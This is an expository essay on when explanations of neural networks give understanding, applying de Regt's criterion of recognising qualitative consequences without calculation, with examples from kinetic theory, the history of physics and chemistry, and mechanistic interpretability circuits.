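# When an Explanation of a Neural Network Gives Understanding: Standards of Intelligibility That Vary with Context

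## Explaining a neural network and understanding one

A neural network is a computer program produced by training rather than written line by line. Engineers choose its general shape and a training procedure, which then adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the program until it does a task well, such as ranking job applicants or continuing a piece of text. Researchers can inspect every one of those numbers and still be unable to say why the network gave the answer it did. The field of interpretability, also called explainable AI, has produced many explanations meant to supply these reasons. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about when such an explanation gives anybody understanding of the network. They disagree partly about networks and partly about the older question of what a person gains when an explanation of anything succeeds.

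### What there is to explain

The basic unit of a network, the neuron, does very little. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. For inputs x₁ to xₙ it computes

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

and the result, a, is the neuron's activation for that input. A common choice of f leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 and no bias, given the numbers 3 and 2, gets 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and puts out 0; given 6 and 2, it puts out 1. Neurons stand in layers. Each layer takes the activations of the layer before as its input, and the last layer yields the output, which might be a label or a probability for every possible next word. Language models add other operations, notably attention, which moves information from one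 position in a text to another, but weights govern those too. Once training ends the weights stay put. The activations change with every input.

Räz's *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024) describes how neural networks are usually trained. Engineers collect examples with correct answers, such as pictures of animals labelled with the animals' names. An optimisation procedure changes the weights to reduce the gap between the network's answers and the correct ones, and the engineers then test the network on examples not used in training. Nobody decides what a given weight is for. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) points out that developers design the rules of training, while the specific behaviours emerge from the training itself.

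Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, notes that anyone with access to a network's code can usually look up the algorithm and the form of the function it computes. Yet people still describe networks as black boxes, and Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that examining the training data and all the weights, biases and structure will not let anyone understand a network's specific decisions. One reason he gives is that training involves chance. This seems to matter less than he thinks, because chance affects which weights training arrives at, but afterwards a researcher can normally repeat the same computation as often as they like. His other reason is that nobody can trace successes and failures to particular causal paths inside the network, but researchers have traced some since he wrote.

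The part of the argument that survives is about how many connections a network has and how tangled its functions are. According to OpenAI, each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. Someone who worked through all the arithmetic for one input would get the output and show that it had to follow, but would have little idea what might have changed it without redoing the arithmetic.

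Researchers disagree about how far individual neurons mix unrelated meanings. One image-recognition network has a neuron that responds both to foxes' faces and to the fronts of cars, which looks like an arbitrary pairing. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire proposed that the neuron responds to pointy things, as the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported. It also fires for cats' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face. Using AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. In 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of that model's neurons. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the change is large. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that this settles much, because understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture.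 The same neuron might do something quite different in combination with another.

### Scores on inputs, accounts of parts

Most explanations of networks belong to one of two families. One family, input attribution, scores each part of an input for its share in the output. In an example Boge borrows from Kevin Baum and colleagues, an automated hiring system ranks an applicant, April, last, perhaps because she is a Black woman. An input attribution would score each entry in her application, including her years of experience, a gap in employment, and whatever gives away her race. If the input were a photograph, it would score the pixels. Different methods compute these scores differently. The scores concern a single output, and they leave out what happens between the application and the ranking.

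The other family of explanations describes what happens inside the network. In the programming language Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. OpenAI researchers trained language models in which most weights are zero, and in one of them they found a handful of parts that choose the matching closing mark. One part detects quotation marks and another detects which kind they are. An attention operation then copies the kind of the opening mark to the place where the closing mark is due. These parts still performed the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the few connections among these parts. Such a set of connected parts, which together carry out an identifiable computation, is called a circuit.

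Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour in this second way, by its internal parts, their roles and their causal interactions. It is no longer confined to toy tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), the field mainly seeks insights that are intelligible to researchers and developers, and does not directly address end users or the public. The field also uses human judgement to weigh its evidence. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as still largely a qualitative science that relies more on such judgement than on compact mathematical laws.

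The word "feature" is confusing here because the two families use it differently. In machine learning generally, a feature is an input variable, such as April's years of experience or the colour of one pixel. In mechanistic interpretability, it is something inside the network. Williams and colleagues observe that even there, the word sometimes means the internal component and sometimes what the component represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content.

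The term "learned feature" avoids most of the ambiguity of "feature." A learned feature is a pattern of activity inside a network, often a direction in its activation space, that represents something in the input or the task. A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 activations, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, so a learned feature can involve many neurons at once. This report calls entries in the data "input variables" and calls an explanation that scores them an "input attribution" rather than a "feature-based" explanation.

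Explanations from either family can be wrong about the network. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network computes. An attribution that traced April's ranking to her short work history would be unfaithful if the network had relied on her name, even if the explanation seemed sensible to the hiring manager. Páez accepts some unfaithfulness, arguing that scientists learn a good deal from idealised models that are literally false. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because a physicist who assumes a frictionless plane knows that she has left out friction, while the hiring manager doesn't know what the attribution has left out.

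### Something stated and something gained

Räz's working definition of an explanation is an answer to a why-question, such as why a model closed a string with a double quotation mark and not a single one. The answer may take the form of sentences, a diagram or a table of scores. It can sit in a file that nobody opens, but understanding can't. *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009) describes explanation as a relation between what explains and what needs explaining, and understanding as a relation between those two things and a person.

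Whether an explanation gives understanding depends partly on the person receiving it. A researcher who knows what attention does may look at a drawing of the circuit and understand how the model handles quotation marks. The hiring manager probably won't, and it would be odd to call that a defect in the drawing. Páez makes the same point about doctors and parole officers, whom nobody expects to acquire a computer scientist's expertise, and he agrees with Tim Miller and colleagues that AI researchers too often build explanations for themselves.

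De Regt and colleagues also distinguish understanding a phenomenon from understanding the theory or model that people use to explain it. With a network, the phenomenon is its behaviour, and the scores or the circuit diagram are used to explain it. Someone may be unable to follow the diagram, or may follow it and still misunderstand the behaviour because the diagram is unfaithful.

### Whose understanding, and of what

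"Understanding" comes up in debates about neural networks in at least three ways, which Beisbart distinguishes in *Digging deeper with deep learning*. His example is weather forecasting. Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained an ensemble of 32 networks with almost no meteorology built in, and its forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European model. One can ask whether people understand these networks, whether the networks help people understand the weather, or whether the networks themselves understand the weather.

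Beisbart's own concern is understanding the weather, and he argues that a scientist who simply takes a correct forecast from a network does not thereby understand why the storm came. For that, the network would have to contain an explanation of the storm, and she typically cannot know whether it does. He is partly answering Emily Sullivan, who denies that a model must be simple or transparent to help people understand phenomena. Beisbart partly agrees with her, accepting that scientists can draw explanatory information out of a network through a longer investigation.

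*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a computer that serves as an instrument or a source of ideas from an "agent of understanding", which itself transfers scientific concepts to new phenomena. Whether a network understands in this sense is a separate question from whether its makers understand how it works.

Boge doubts that many people outside computer science want to understand a neural network for its own sake. He argues that scientists ultimately want to understand their subject matter, and that the ultimate aim in legal settings is to settle who is responsible. That seems right about those groups, but some people do need to know about the network itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes investigations at Anthropic into misbehaviour by its AI systems, which often depend on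 finding what contextual factors drove a model's decisions. According to the same update, the team has moved away from its long-term agenda of fully understanding the mechanisms of networks, towards work likely to help with safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. Its members still want to understand networks, but for use in safety work.

### Hempel's view and what replaced it

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science would have thought it a mistake to judge an explanation by whether a person understands it. Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation dominated the subject until the 1970s, held that a good scientific explanation is an argument that derives the thing to be explained from at least one general law and some particular circumstances. Hu (2021), in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, gives a simple example: an infant has Down's syndrome because her cells have three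 copies of chromosome 21, and any infant whose cells have three copies has the syndrome. For Hempel, the quality of this explanation does not depend on whether anyone can follow it. He wrote that a word like "comprehensible" belongs to the "psychological and pragmatic aspects of explanation", and he is usually read as regarding understanding as a by-product of explanation, of interest to psychologists.

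His reason still holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) notes that a conspiracy theory can give its audience a rich sense of understanding, while a correct explanation can fail to give one.

The usual reading of Hempel may be too crude. Hu collects passages in which Hempel makes understanding the goal, such as his remark that scientific explanation "seeks to provide a systematic understanding of empirical phenomena". To reconcile this with Hempel's insistence on objectivity, Hu suggests that the goal is understanding for ideal scientists, who can follow any argument, but admits that Hempel never explicitly distinguished ideal scientists from actual ones. De Regt reads the same material as showing that the only understanding Hempel thought legitimate was nothing beyond the explanation itself.

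A trained network is a hard case for Hempel on either reading. April's ranking follows by arithmetic from the network's weights and her application. The argument is valid, its premises are true, and they show that the ranking was to be expected, which is the sense in which Hempel thought an explanation lets us understand. He also required a law, and it is debatable whether the network's formula, which covers every application the network might receive, counts as one. Perhaps an ideal scientist would understand the ranking from this derivation, but nobody in the hiring department would, and neither would the engineers.

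De Regt and colleagues recount how philosophers returned in stages to the topic of understanding. In 1962 Michael Scriven argued that understanding is no more subjective than knowing, since teachers test for both in exams. In 1974 Michael Friedman argued that any theory of explanation must include an account of the kind of understanding explanations provide. He proposed that explanations provide understanding by reducing the number of separate facts people have to accept as given. Wesley Salmon later proposed that they do so by revealing causal mechanisms. Friedman still agreed with Hempel that what counts as an explanation should not vary with the tastes of scientists or historical periods.

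The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Henk de Regt with the further step of separating the feeling of understanding from understanding itself. The feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Many people believe they know how turning the pedals drives a bicycle forward, but when psychologists ask for details, their accounts are often badly wrong. This separation made it easier to treat understanding as an aim of science, as de Regt and Dieks do in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003). Krenn and colleagues argue for the same aim by imagining an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment. Scientists would use it heavily, but they would still want to know how the predictions came about.

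Many philosophers tie understanding to abilities rather than to the feeling of understanding. A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. Beisbart reproduces Alison Hills's list of such abilities. Someone who understands why a thing happened can follow another person's explanation of it, put the explanation in her own words, and reason from cause to outcome and back. She can also reason this way about similar cases. For the quotation-mark circuit, this last ability separates understanding from recitation. Anyone can repeat that the model copies the opening mark, but a person who understands the circuit can work out that if someone disabled the part that registers the kind of mark, the model should still register that a mark had occurred but should lose its basis for choosing between single and double.

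Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding amounts to knowing a correct explanation and requires no special abilities. Bradford Skow objects that a person can know that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid and still not understand why it turned red. Others reply that such a person understands a little. The dispute matters in practice for neural networks because, on Khalifa's view, the hiring manager might need only a correct explanation and good grounds for believing it.

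Even if Hills is right, her list doesn't specify how a person must reach her conclusions, which matters a great deal for networks. An engineer with the weights and a computer can calculate the new output for any changed input, yet may understand no more than before. De Regt and Dieks address this by asking what people can recognise without exact calculation. This leaves the question of what a person must be able to do unaided, and with which skills, before an explanation of a network counts as understood.

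## The test of recognising consequences without calculation

De Regt and Dieks illustrate their answer with the example of a gas. Suppose someone heats a sealed metal can of air. According to the kinetic theory, air consists of moving molecules, and its pressure comes from the molecules hitting the walls of the can. Heat makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often. Anyone who understands this can see that the pressure has to rise without solving an equation.

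The same reasoning works for other cases. In a smaller can at the same temperature, molecules travel a shorter distance between the walls, so they hit them more often and the pressure is higher. If one end of the can is a piston and the air heats up at constant pressure, the piston must move outwards so that the faster molecules have further to go. Santillana's *The kinetic theory of gases*, from a school textbook, explains both cases to pupils in words.

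The exact relation takes a little more work. *Kinetic Theory of Gases*, an introductory physics text, imagines a cube with edges of length L, in which a third of the N molecules travel back and forth between each pair of opposite walls at speed v. A molecule of mass m that bounces off a wall reverses its momentum, a change of 2mv, and returns to that wall after 2L/v seconds. Its average force on the wall is the change divided by the time, mv²/L. Multiplying by N/3 molecules and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives the pressure P, and since the volume V is L³,

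PV = ⅓Nmv²

The speed appears squared because faster molecules hit both harder and more often. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the pressure. Reasoning in words doesn't give the factor of four, but it does show that the pressure rises and why. Ducheyne, in *Understanding (in) Newton's Argument for Universal Gravitation*, quotes De Regt and Dieks as holding that the reasoning in words gives understanding before any detailed calculation, and that this understanding then guides the calculations.

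### The definitions

De Regt developed the idea into a full theory in his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the book's central definitions in a comparison of scientific disciplines.

Intelligibility is "the value that scientists attribute to the cluster of qualities of a theory" that make the theory easier to use. The theory needs these qualities in only one of its representations, such as a diagram or a particular set of equations.

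Under the Criterion for Understanding Phenomena (CUP), a phenomenon P is scientifically understood if and only if some explanation of P is based on an intelligible theory T and meets two basic epistemic values, empirical adequacy and internal consistency. Roughly, the explanation must fit what people observe and not contradict itself.

Under the Criterion for the Intelligibility of Theories (CIT₁), a theory T is intelligible to scientists in a context C if they "can recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". They need to be able to do this with only one representation of T.

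A qualitative consequence is about the direction or kind of a change rather than its amount. A characteristic consequence presumably must depend on what is distinctive about the theory. The kinetic theory implies that the sealed can weighs the same after heating, but someone who recognised only that would show no grasp of how gases work.

CIT₁ is about the theory, whereas CUP is about the phenomenon. Scientists who pass CIT₁ have the right combination of skills and theory to start work, but they must still use the theory to build an adequate and consistent model of the phenomenon before anyone can understand the phenomenon through it. De Regt told Ducheyne in 2007 that CIT₁ covers only the first step in coming to understand a theory. The theory does not have to be true. According to de Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, the crucial condition for understanding is that the theory is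 intelligible, not that it is true. Kareem Khalifa objects that a just-so story might then qualify.

### Why a theory has to be usable

The statement that gases consist of particles obeying Newton's laws implies very little about the air in the can until somebody decides what the particles are like. The simplest choice is the ideal gas model, in which molecules have no size and don't attract one another. De Regt (2019), in *From Explanation to Understanding*, points out that this model can't be deduced from the kinetic theory, because physicists have to idealise and approximate to get it. It doesn't follow from measurements either. De Regt takes this view of models from Nancy Cartwright, Margaret Morrison and other philosophers who studied how scientists apply theories.

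The right modelling choices depend on what the model is for. Ignoring the size of molecules works for air in an ordinary can, but not for a gas compressed almost to a liquid, so the van der Waals model gives molecules a size and lets them attract one another. For gases such as oxygen, whose molecules have two atoms each, physicists modelled each molecule as a dumbbell. A dumbbell can spin as well as travel, so some of the heat goes into spinning, and the gas needs more heat for each degree of warming. Physicists had no rule for choosing the dumbbell, and they couldn't calculate anything with it until they had chosen it. Choosing well requires a rough idea of how a dumbbell would behave before doing the calculation.

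This is the main argument for requiring intelligible theories. I think it is a good one for building models, but it is less clear whether it also covers people who receive a finished explanation. De Regt had written that explaining takes the skill of constructing deductive arguments from what one knows. Newman (2012), in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, imagines a person who lacks this skill. She knows the explanation of why a plane stays up and can follow other people's derivations, but can't produce any herself. Newman says she surely still understands why the plane stays up.

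CIT₁ is less demanding than that, since she might well recognise that a plane loses lift when it slows down. Newman anticipates this reply but doubts that it helps, because many scientific explanations involve mathematics about as hard as adding up the pressure over a plane's whole surface. The gas example suggests that he is too pessimistic, since some consequences of a theory can be easy to see even when the exact theory is hard. But recognising a consequence is a smaller achievement than building a model. A pupil who can tell that the pressure in a can rises when it is heated could hardly have invented the van der Waals model. De Regt treats success at recognition as a sign that people can use the theory to build models, but experiments would be needed to show how reliable that sign is.

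A case from particle physics shows what a theory without intuitive consequences is like. James Bjorken derived mathematical scaling laws for the way particles scatter, but the physicist Paschos complained that nobody seemed to understand what the scaling meant. Richard Feynman then proposed that the scattering came from small constituents, which he called partons and which physicists later identified with quarks. De Regt and Höhl, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, argue that Feynman's picture made the result intelligible because people could now reason about it qualitatively. Khalifa, whose book they are reviewing, argues instead that Bjorken's explanation lacked the underlying physics and enough experimental support, and that the pictures were useful only for comparing and testing hypotheses. The case can't settle the disagreement, because Feynman supplied the missing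 physics and the picture together.

### Standards that changed

De Regt claims that the qualities scientists need in a theory vary with their skills and background. Lawler reports in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility* that De Regt supports this with three case studies from the history of physics, on gravity, mechanical models and the role of pictures in quantum theory.

When Isaac Newton published his theory of gravitation in 1687, many of the best natural philosophers in Europe thought that only contact could explain motion. Christiaan Huygens wrote that an intelligible cause of weight had to start from bodies made of the same matter, differing only in size, shape and motion, with no tendency to approach one another. Newton applied a different standard in a letter he drafted in 1712, arguing that a person can understand how the wheels of a clock depend on one another without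 knowing why the weight that drives them is heavy. His opponents continued for decades to develop theories in which a swirling fluid pushes the planets around. Later physicists grew up with attraction at a distance and were comfortable using it.

The demand for mechanism returned in another form in the nineteenth century, when Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, made building a mechanical model his test of whether anybody understood a subject. This approach produced plenty of good physics, including the kinetic theory. But quantum theory had no mechanical model that worked in general, and physicists had to decide how much this mattered. Werner Heisenberg's 1925 version of the theory gave no picture of an electron's path. Erwin Schrödinger disliked this and hoped that his own version, published the next year, would restore one.

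Feynman later said that "nobody understands quantum mechanics". Höhl, in *Scientific Understanding*, cites the remark as a sign of how contested the word "understanding" is. By the recognition test, Feynman was probably wrong, at least about himself, because he could reason about the consequences of quantum theory as well as anyone alive and invented diagrams that physicists still use to do so. He presumably meant that nobody can picture what is going on. De Regt regards visualisability as one of several qualities that can make a theory usable, and people with other tools may not need it.

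In chemistry, the standard changed together with the theory. For most of the eighteenth century, chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought combustible materials released into the air. They held that a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air has taken up all the phlogiston it can. One can see without arithmetic that the candle should go out sooner in a smaller jar. Chemists also knew that a metal gains weight when it turns into what they called its calx, although it should be losing phlogiston. De Regt notes that they did not consider this fatal to the theory, because their subject was mainly qualitative, they were explaining the properties of substances rather than their composition, and they regarded weight as a property that could change in a reaction. The difficulty looked much worse once Antoine Lavoisier made composition and weighing central.

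De Regt concludes that phlogiston theory was plausibly intelligible to chemists before Lavoisier. His evidence is fairly indirect. He argues from how well the theory suited the chemistry of the time and from the explanations and discoveries chemists made with it, not from records of chemists predicting results in their heads.

### Nine disciplines

The 2026 comparison, written by ten researchers, examines whether the theory holds outside physics. It sketches how people seek understanding in theoretical physics, astrophysics, chemistry, geoscience, biology, neuroscience, psychology, engineering and mathematics. Its stated aim is to highlight practices the theory can account for, so the cases that did not fit are more informative than those that did.

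Chemistry fits this test well, perhaps better than physics. Chemists can solve the basic quantum equations exactly only for the tiniest molecules, so they picture the regions where electrons are likely to be and judge whether two molecules could line up so that these regions overlap and form a bond. They also recognise recurring groups of atoms and predict how a new molecule will behave from how those groups behaved in others. Geoscientists can see that a river standing high above the surrounding plain is more likely to break out in a flood and carve a new channel. Astrophysicists often work from computer simulations of stars, and even the people who run a simulation may not see why it produced the result it did. Some come to understand the result by imagining the star as it evolves, while others find a long mathematical derivation more useful.

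The phrase "without performing exact calculations" is harder to apply in engineering. An engineer may use software that computes the stress at thousands of points in a building and colours the drawing accordingly, and then reason from the colours. De Regt and colleagues count this as intelligibility, although the computer has done a great deal of exact calculation. That seems right if she can judge where the stress would move if she took out a column. If she has to run the program again to answer every such question, she is only reading off results.

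The authors find that theoretical physicists are rarely content with a derivation alone and want an interpretation in physical language, preferably one with causes and mechanisms. Physicists also use mathematics to make theories easier to work with, for example by finding a symmetry that simplifies a problem.

CIT₁ is worded in terms of theories, which makes it hard to apply in neuroscience, a field with many models and almost no fundamental theories. To explain how a brain keeps working after an injury, researchers may treat it as a network and borrow theorems from mathematics. One popular idea is the "small world", in which most connections are local but a few long ones keep any two points only a few steps apart. Several quite different arrangements of connections have this property, and researchers have to work out by qualitative reasoning what it amounts to in each case. This work involves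 no theory of the brain that they could find intelligible, so Daniel Kostić and Khalifa proposed in 2025 to replace "theory" with "representation". Under their criterion, CIR, a representation R is intelligible for scientists in context C if they "can recognize the qualitatively ...". A representation can be a model, a diagram or a simulation.

De Regt and colleagues accept the change and revise CUP. The new version, CUP*, requires the explanation of P to involve an intelligible representation of P, whereas CUP required it to be based on an intelligible theory. The requirements of adequacy and consistency are unchanged.

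Even this is too narrow for parts of biology. Natural history remains an important source of understanding in fields such as behavioural ecology, but naturalists do little exact calculation, so doing without it does not show that they understand. The authors expect biology to need several criteria. Most psychological theories are already qualitative and yield unclear predictions, so they have few definite consequences to recognise. They tend to give accounts of how something could possibly come about, and CUP would have to be broader to include those. Mathematics has no phenomena in the ordinary sense, so the authors suggest treating theorems as the phenomena and definitions as the theories. For example, a student who sees vectors as combinations of a few basic ones can tell why any two vector spaces of the same finite dimension have the same structure.

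Visualisability is highly valued nearly everywhere, and so is having some qualitative way of reading a theory or model. The skills differ a great deal between fields. Psychologists may use empathy, for example, and engineers learn to break a system down into functions.

### What it means to fail

CIT₁ is a sufficient but not a necessary condition for intelligibility, so failing the test does not show that a theory is unintelligible to someone. An astrophysicist who gets nothing from imagining a star but can derive its behaviour at length may still be able to build good models. The subscript allows for other possible criteria, which de Regt and colleagues call CIT₂ and CIT₃ but do not formulate.

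Lawler objects that de Regt can't then present CIT₁, as he sometimes does, as a test of whether a theory is intelligible. Lawler is right, though this may not matter much in practice. A one-sided test is still useful, as long as nobody takes failure to show that the theory is unintelligible to the people tested. Anyone who thinks that people who fail still find the theory intelligible needs other evidence, such as working models those people have built with it, and without that evidence the question stays open.

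She also suggests that recognising consequences is a manifestation of intelligibility rather than a condition for it. Newman similarly objects that the whole account helps us spot understanding but doesn't explain what it is. The distinction matters for someone who knows only that storms follow a falling barometer, and who can recognise without calculation that a low reading means bad weather. If recognition is enough for intelligibility, this bare correlation is intelligible, and Lawler says that de Regt is committed to letting a correlation provide understanding. If recognition is only a sign of intelligibility, de Regt can say that the sign is misleading in this case. The second option seems better to me. The theory would lose little, but CIT₁ would be weaker than a sufficient condition.

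### Newton's theory in Huygens's hands

Ducheyne thinks the theory is too strong in another respect, and his example is again Huygens. Huygens called attraction absurd and explained weight by a fluid of tiny particles that swirls around the earth and pushes slower bodies towards the centre. Yet he was one of Newton's most capable readers, and he worked out an observation that could decide between their theories.

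In 1672 and 1673 Jean Richer found that a pendulum that beats seconds has to be shorter at Cayenne, near the equator, than in Paris, which implies that gravity is weaker near the equator. Huygens attributed the whole difference to the earth's rotation, which tends to throw bodies outwards, most strongly at the equator. On Newton's theory the rotation also makes the earth bulge, and the pull at the surface, which comes from all the particles of the earth together, is weaker on the bulge. Newton's theory therefore implies a larger difference between Paris and the equator than Huygens's does. Good measurements were hard to get, and the matter was not settled in Newton's favour until the eighteenth century.

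Ducheyne concludes that Huygens understood Newton's theory both qualitatively and quantitatively, even though he found its central notion unintelligible. De Regt and Dieks had written that scientific understanding requires the appropriate combination of skills and intelligibility-enhancing virtues. Ducheyne argues that if they were right, Newton and Huygens should not have been able to understand each other's theories, but they clearly did.

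This is a problem for that sentence, but I don't think it is one for CIT₁. Huygens could tell what Newton's theory implied about pendulums, and Ducheyne himself credits him with a qualitative grasp of it. The theory was therefore intelligible to him by CIT₁. When Huygens denied that attraction was intelligible, he meant that it could not be a real cause in nature, whereas De Regt is asking whether people can work with a theory.

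The case does show a mismatch between the definition of intelligibility and the test for it. The definition is about what scientists value, and the test is about what they can do. Maxwell satisfied both with the kinetic theory. Huygens had the ability but rejected the theory's central idea. A defender could answer that Huygens did value other qualities of the theory, since its mathematical results impressed him. It would be simpler to judge intelligibility by the ability alone.

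### What it takes to be "based on" a theory

CUP requires an explanation to be "based on" an intelligible theory, and Khalifa finds it unclear what "based on" involves. It can't mean that scientists deduce the explanation from the theory, because de Regt's argument about models depends on their not doing so. It should also mean more than that someone had the theory in mind at the time. According to Lawler, de Regt allows a theory to play only a constraining role and a loose collection of principles to count as a theory, and Khalifa thinks both are too broad.

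The looseness makes it hard for de Regt to exclude intelligent design while including psychology and sociology. He excludes intelligent design because nobody can use its principles to construct specific explanations that fit the facts. But he admits that the principles of psychology and sociology are loosely defined, and Khalifa doubts that they do much better at producing good explanations. Zhao and Wang raise a different objection in *Experiments and Phenomenological Laws in Scientific Understanding*. They argue that explanatory understanding doesn't always need a theory, because experiments can provide it, and so can phenomenological laws, which describe a regularity without describing what underlies it. Boyle's law, that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure, was such a law until the kinetic theory explained it.

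CUP* removes part of the difficulty, since scientists no longer need a theory, only an intelligible representation. But it requires only that the explanation "involve" that representation, which is if anything vaguer than "based on". A lecturer could show a clear diagram alongside an explanation that doesn't depend on it, and the audience might recognise every consequence of the diagram without understanding the explanation. To exclude this, the criterion would need to require that the explanation rely on the consequences people recognise.

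### Whether a varying standard has any force

If each community has its own standard of intelligibility, De Regt's theory may seem only to record what scientists happen to like. He raises this objection himself. Other philosophers disagree about whether his account is subjective. Newman describes it as subjective in character, while *Understanding Physics* (2021) treats it as a candidate for an objectivist theory of understanding.

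He replies that the standard varies, since different skills count in different groups, but the result of applying it does not depend on anyone's opinion. Whether a particular group of chemists or physicists can recognise the consequences of a theory without calculating is a fact about them, and they may be wrong about it, like the people who were sure they knew how a bicycle works. One could find out by giving them an unfamiliar case and comparing their answer with what the theory implies.

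I find this convincing against the charge that anything goes, but the theory still gives little help in judging between contexts. De Regt draws on Hasok Chang's comparison of the phlogiston chemists with Lavoisier's followers. Both groups wanted to explain combustion, respiration and acids, but the phlogiston chemists also cared about minerals and the weather, and Lavoisier's followers about heat and the chemistry of salts. They also disagreed about what made a solution good. Chang sees no clear reason to prefer either theory at the end of the eighteenth century, and CIT₁ would not have supplied one, because each group could presumably have passed the test with its own theory. Any comparison has to come from the other half of CUP, adequacy and consistency, and de Regt allows scientists to rank and apply even those differently in different contexts.

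The objectivity of the test also depends on deciding beforehand which consequences are characteristic and how much working out is allowed before it counts as exact calculation. For a gas, physicists agree on both questions so completely that the decisions go unnoticed. Nobody has yet made these decisions for a trained network, where it is not even obvious whose context should count.

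## Applying the test to a trained network

CIT₁, the recognition test, concerns what people can foresee from a theory, but training a network doesn't involve writing down a theory of it. Training produces a file of weights, to which researchers later add scores, diagrams and conjectures. Kostić and Khalifa's version of the test replaces "theory" with "representation", which covers all of these, but it doesn't specify which of them a person should be able to reason with.

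### What takes the theory's place

The full mathematics of the network, meaning its architecture and every weight, is the obvious candidate, but a reader can foresee very little from it. It implies everything the network will do, and it is exact, so calculating with it doesn't require the idealisations that physicists need for the kinetic theory. Take again a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 and no bias, which outputs zero whenever its sum is negative. If the second input is 2, raising the first from 3 to 4 leaves the output at 0, while raising it from 6 to 7 lifts the output from 1 to 1.5. The effect of the first input therefore depends on the second. In a network with millions of neurons, the effect of one input can depend on all the others at once, through every layer.

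A trained network is hard to explain because of its size rather than because it is mathematical. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, argue that a neural network with few connections could be explainable while a large regression model, which only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, is not.

A general hypothesis about how networks work, such as the hypothesis that learned features are directions in activation space, looks more like a scientific theory. Suppose a layer of a language model has such a direction, d, for French text, and d has length 1. If a is the list of the layer's activations, the amount of "French" present is d·a, the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching entry of d. Adding 3d to the activations raises that amount by 3 and doesn't change the amount along any direction at right angles to d. Someone who understands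 this can predict that a weighted sum of the activations should distinguish French texts from others, and that pushing the activations along d should make the model's output more French. But they can't tell from the hypothesis alone whether this particular model has a direction for French, or what the later layers do with it. A physicist who knows that gases consist of particles, but hasn't decided what the particles are like, is in much the same position.

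An account of one circuit is narrower and gives more foresight. Merry and colleagues describe a part of a health-risk model that computes

f(age) = β₁(age − 50)² + β₀

where β₁ is positive. In words, this part produces a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at 50. Anyone who has understood those words can tell that a person of 35 and a person of 65 get the same contribution from their age, and that the years from 60 to 70 add more risk than the years from 50 to 60. They don't need to know β₁ or β₀. They have no idea, however, what the model does with blood pressure, or whether it adds the two risks together or multiplies them. Merry and colleagues conclude that the way parts combine needs an explanation of its own.

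An account of a circuit does roughly the job that the ideal gas model does in physics, and it is the best candidate for what people should be able to reason with. General hypotheses help researchers find such accounts and help readers follow them. The weights correspond to the gas in the can, because the account has to fit them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand, and that the fit between an explanation and a network is therefore well defined. One could accept that the fit is well defined without accepting that networks contain explanations, since anyone with access to a network can alter it and compare the result with what the account implies.

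### Whether the weights explain anything

Some philosophers would object to demoting the weights in this way. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that networks are already explainable by four standard accounts of scientific explanation. On Hempel's best-known account, one explains why a network put a picture in a certain class by deducing the result from the network's weights and connections, the picture's pixel values, and the rule that the network picks the most probable class. Hempel's other account does the same with statistical laws. The remaining two accounts require causal processes or a mechanism, and Erasmus and colleagues find both in the network's nodes and the signals between them. They grant that complexity can make an explanation harder to understand, but argue that it is still an explanation, just as a deduction from a thousand premises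 is still a deduction. They use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into one that people understand more easily.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that calling a trained network's outputs explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is just the machine states that produced the output, because every output then has one. Erasmus and colleagues also reject that definition of explanation. If an explanation must be a true statement that somebody can give, Páez thinks the claim is false, because nobody can give one for a deep network.

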